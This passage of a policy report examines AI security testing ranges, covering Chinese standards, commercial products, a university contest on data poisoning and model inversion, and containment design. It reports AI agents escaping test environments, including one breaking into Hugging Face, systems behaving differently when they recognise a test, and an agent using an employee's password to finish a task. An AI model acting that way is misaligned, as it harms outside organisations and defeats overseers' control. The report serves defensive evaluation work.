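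Peng Cheng Laboratory, a research centre in Shenzhen, issued contracts for an AI range in 2019, within months of opening and two years before MIIT called for one. The range's purpose is less clear. Cary describes the laboratory's security work mainly as using AI to attack and defend networks, so the range may have been meant for that rather than for testing the security of AI systems.

The security company Qi An Xin won the contract to build that range, and later led the drafting of a Chinese standard for testing ordinary software on ranges. An industry alliance issued the final version, *Autonomous and controllable cybersecurity technology*, in June 2025. In the drafting note (2024), Qi An Xin reports on a small survey of two testing organisations and three range projects. It concludes that without a range, testers can only carry out simple compliance checks, and can't attack and defend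 the software in a complex environment. Qi An Xin profits from ranges, so its conclusion deserves some caution, but the national standard for generative AI does have the weakness the company describes.

### What AI ranges test now

Several companies outside China now sell AI ranges, often to test AI agents that attack or defend computer networks. Help Net Security's *Hack The Box helps enterprises evaluate AI agents for cybersecurity roles* (2026) describes one released in October 2026. A customer connects an agent, gives it a job such as testing a network for weaknesses, and receives a score for the job and a pass or fail for each environment. The customer can repeat the test whenever the agent changes. The results are useful to a security department, but they don't show whether other kinds of AI systems, such as a bank's payment assistant, are safe.

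Cloud Range, an American company, addresses a little more of the bank's problem. Its range can test whether an AI system leaks data, keeps proper logs or produces unintended outputs in office and industrial networks, according to Help Net Security's *Cloud Range launches AI Validation Range to safely test and secure AI* (2026). Both companies describe their own products, and neither announcement includes test results.

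The UK's AI Security Institute uses ranges to measure how well AI agents carry out multi-step attacks. SpecterOps designed and built some of these ranges, and in its brochure (SpecterOps, 2026) the institute explains that the ranges require an agent to plan over a long period and move between machines. An agent may solve each separate puzzle in a benchmark but lose track of a longer attack, and only the longer test reveals this.

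*DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to what MIIT wanted, because it tests attacks on the agent itself. DTap has more than 50 simulated environments in 14 fields, including copies of PayPal, Google Workspace and the messaging service Slack. Testers can use them to check whether an attacker can get an agent to delete a user's data or make an unauthorised payment. DTap falls between an attack-and-defence platform and a range, because it reproduces the services around an agent but is mainly a tool for attacking the agent.

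### A student contest with three "ranges"

China's 2026 university contest in AI security has a range with published rules. Shanghai Jiao Tong University's contest guide opens with scenarios from finance, power, low-altitude flight, industry, medicine and city management. In one, an attacker paints a mark on an electricity pylon, and an inspection drone with a backdoor in its model mistakes the pylon for a landing pad. In another, poisoned data causes a grid operator to underestimate a city's peak demand by 30 per cent, so parts of the city lose power. In a third, an attacker uses model inversion, repeatedly querying a bank's credit model to work out customers' incomes and past defaults.

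The contest itself is much narrower. Students edit the code of three algorithms, and the organisers call each task a range:

- **Poison detection.** The platform randomly poisons a share of a dataset, for example 10 per cent, and the students' code has to find the poisoned records.
- **Defence against model inversion.** The platform tries to reconstruct a model's training data by querying it, and the students' code has to prevent this.
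- **Watermark detection.** The platform trains a model to put a hidden mark in its outputs, and the students' code has to recover the mark, which could help an owner prove that somebody copied the model.

Each university could send up to three teams to the final on 22 August 2026. The platform reran the whole task for every submission, scored it automatically, and added up each team's best results from the three tasks. The tasks include no drones, power grids or hospital staff, and none involves prompt injection, although the guide lists it as a threat. In this report's terms, the three "ranges" are small attack-and-defence platforms.

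The scoring also leaves gaps. In the poison task, a team's score is the proportion of poisoned records that it correctly selects. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 records are poisoned. If the score is the share of those 1,000 that a team finds, code that flags all 10,000 gets full marks, even though removing the flagged records would leave no data. A team that finds 900 and wrongly flags 50 clean records gets only 90 per cent. In the inversion task, a model that answers at random would leak almost nothing, and the published rules don't mention any check that the protected model still works. The organisers may have closed these gaps in the software, and simple rules are reasonable for a one-day student final, but a bank that used the same scores to choose a defence could choose a bad one.

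### Do the results carry over to real use?

MIIT's fourth implied claim, that test results carry over to real use, depends on realistic test scenarios, which some senior Chinese researchers think the country still lacks. Li Mohan, Fang Binxing and colleagues (2026) review research on the resilience of AI systems in *人工智能韧性研究现状及展望*. They divide resilience into four abilities: to work under difficult conditions, to resist attacks, to recover from damage, and to improve afterwards. They find that most tests measure algorithms in a laboratory, using metrics such as accuracy or attack success rate, and cover only one of the four abilities at a time. Tests rarely reproduce a natural disaster that distorts the data, an intruder who disables a model, or the sudden failure of a component.

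China has many benchmarks for AI risks. Concordia AI has collected more than 200 in a database, according to 新华网's *AI迈入智能体时代 安全能力建设提速* (2026). But two assistants with the same attack success rate can differ greatly in what happens after an attack. If one bank can restore its assistant in ten minutes and another needs three days, a benchmark of doctored invoices won't show the difference.

As a remedy, Li Mohan and colleagues recommend a shared library of realistic, reproducible scenarios for fields such as finance, medicine, transport and industrial control. The scenarios would combine attacks with faults and sudden changes in conditions, and include opponents who adapt to the defence. Testers would also take measurements such as recovery time and the computing power a defence uses. These measurements are useful because some methods of making a model more robust cost over ten times as much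 as ordinary training, and a bank might get more protection by spending that money on checking payments.

Tests that involve people are hard to make both realistic and reproducible. Software can return every virtual machine to a saved state, but a fraud team that has seen the false contract once will look for it the next time. The bank must then use a different team or a different attack, and either change makes the two results harder to compare. If software simulates the fraud team, the runs become comparable but less realistic.

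A replica can also omit the part of the system that fails. In a guide to attack-and-defence drills for agents, the security company 360 warns of "shadow" agents that departments install without telling the security team. A bank that builds its replica from an official list of systems will leave out any agent that isn't on the list. 环球网's *360发布AI Agent攻防演练指南 攻击面防护向智能体延伸* cites a survey by the market research company IDC in which about 64 per cent of companies had shadow agents in live use. That figure may be too high, since 360 sells protection against this problem.

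Real conditions also change after the test. Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) argue in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* that AI agents are close to the maximum score on collections of separate hacking puzzles and that static ranges are becoming easier for them. If an attacking agent breaks into the same undefended machines more quickly each year, its score is weak evidence of how it would perform against a network whose owners respond. The system under test might also recognise the replica and behave differently there, a risk identified in version 3.0 of TC260's framework, so even an exact copy of the bank could give a misleading result.

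A bank can check its range by replaying thefts it has suffered. If staff took nine hours to stop the real theft but take two on the range, the replica is too easy, perhaps because everyone knows an exercise is under way. The bank could then run exercises without warning, or treat the range's times as too optimistic. The vendors don't report any such checks in their announcements.

Until somebody publishes such checks, the fourth claim seems reasonable for two kinds of result, failures and comparisons. A failure on a range usually deserves attention, because the bank can trace the steps and see whether its real systems have the same weakness. Comparisons may also hold fairly well in the real systems. If staff on the range work twice as fast as usual, two alert systems will both look too good, but the better one will probably still come out ahead. An absolute figure, such as "we stop thefts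 within two hours", requires far more details of the replica to be accurate.

### Realism against isolation

To behave as it would at work, an agent needs roughly the same surroundings, which for many agents include the internet. The bank's assistant might look up a supplier's website. But a live connection could also be a way out of the range. The usual solution, which NIST's *Cyber Ranges* describes, is to simulate internet traffic and copy services such as web pages and email inside the range. The copy is bound to be incomplete, and if the assistant refuses a doctored invoice only because the supplier's website is missing, the testers may wrongly credit the bank's defences.

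Isolation failed in at least two cases in 2026. Kimi K3 bypassed the UK institute's test environment in August, and The Standard reports that OpenAI's agents escaped in July and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The OpenAI case is more serious because it is the only one in which the report describes an intrusion into another organisation. One developer is American and the other Chinese, so the problem is hard to blame on one company or one country's rules.

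People who build ranges should therefore assume that the system under test might attack the range itself. They can give it false passwords and invented customer records, which are worthless outside the range. The logs and the off switch should be on machines that the system can't reach. If a test needs a live connection, the operators can open it for that test alone and watch it. They also need to know in advance whom to call if the system reaches somebody else's network, since its owner never agreed to take part.

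Small weaknesses in a range's containment matter more when testing is automated, because a laboratory can do many more runs. If a range contains an agent in 99.99 per cent of runs, a laboratory that does 7,000 independent runs has about an even chance of at least one escape. A second barrier helps only if it fails for different reasons. Two independent barriers that each fail once in 100 runs will both fail once in 10,000 on average, but if one wrong setting disables both, the second adds almost no protection.

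The incidents also affect scoring. In Help Net Security's *Cloud Range lets SOCs benchmark AI agents against human defenders* (2026), Cloud Range's chief executive, Debbie Gordon, points out that an agent can complete its task by a route nobody intended. Suppose the bank's assistant pays the right supplier the right amount, but uses an employee's password to get past a failed connection. A platform that checks only the transfer record would count this as a success. A range can also record the route, if its designers decide beforehand which routes are unacceptable.

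### Training defenders and attackers

Staff who train on a range to stop intrusions also learn how to carry them out. Cary found five Chinese ranges with demonstrable ties to the military or the security services. An executive at the company that supplied the platform for Chengdu's contest said that military teams and public utilities took part. China Aerospace Science and Industry Corporation, a state-owned maker of satellites and missiles, let civilian teams practise attacks on a space system in 2021. In 2019, MIIT funded a civilian university and a military one to develop a way of measuring how well malware works on a range. Defenders can use such a method to check whether their antivirus software is good enough, and attackers can use it to check their malware.

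The evidence is stronger for some ranges than for others. For Peng Cheng Laboratory, Cary infers possible military use from its partners and one professor's research, but cites no known operation. At the time of the survey, nobody had publicly attributed a destructive attack on infrastructure to China. Other countries also train on ranges, and a magazine linked to China's security ministry compared the Chengdu contest to Locked Shields, a NATO exercise.

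AI agents make the dual use of ranges more concerning because an agent can be copied. A range can train a few dozen people at a time, but an agent that learns to break into networks there can run on thousands of computers the next day. In late 2025, 238 teams entered a contest held by Tencent's cloud business to build agents that carry out such break-ins automatically, according to the news site of Xi'an Jiaotong University, whose team came second (XJTU, 2025). Banks pay for authorised break-ins to find their own weaknesses, but a criminal could use an agent built for that work to break in without permission.

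Restricting these skills can hurt defenders too. The Standard reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, to analyse the July intrusion because American models with tighter restrictions were less useful. It seems more practical to control who can use a range, record what they do there, and limit what they can take away.

The replica also needs protection, because anyone who steals it can rehearse attacks on the bank's payment checks and alert rules as well as its model. The bank can reduce this risk by leaving its real alert thresholds out of the replica, but its staff would then be practising with the wrong ones.
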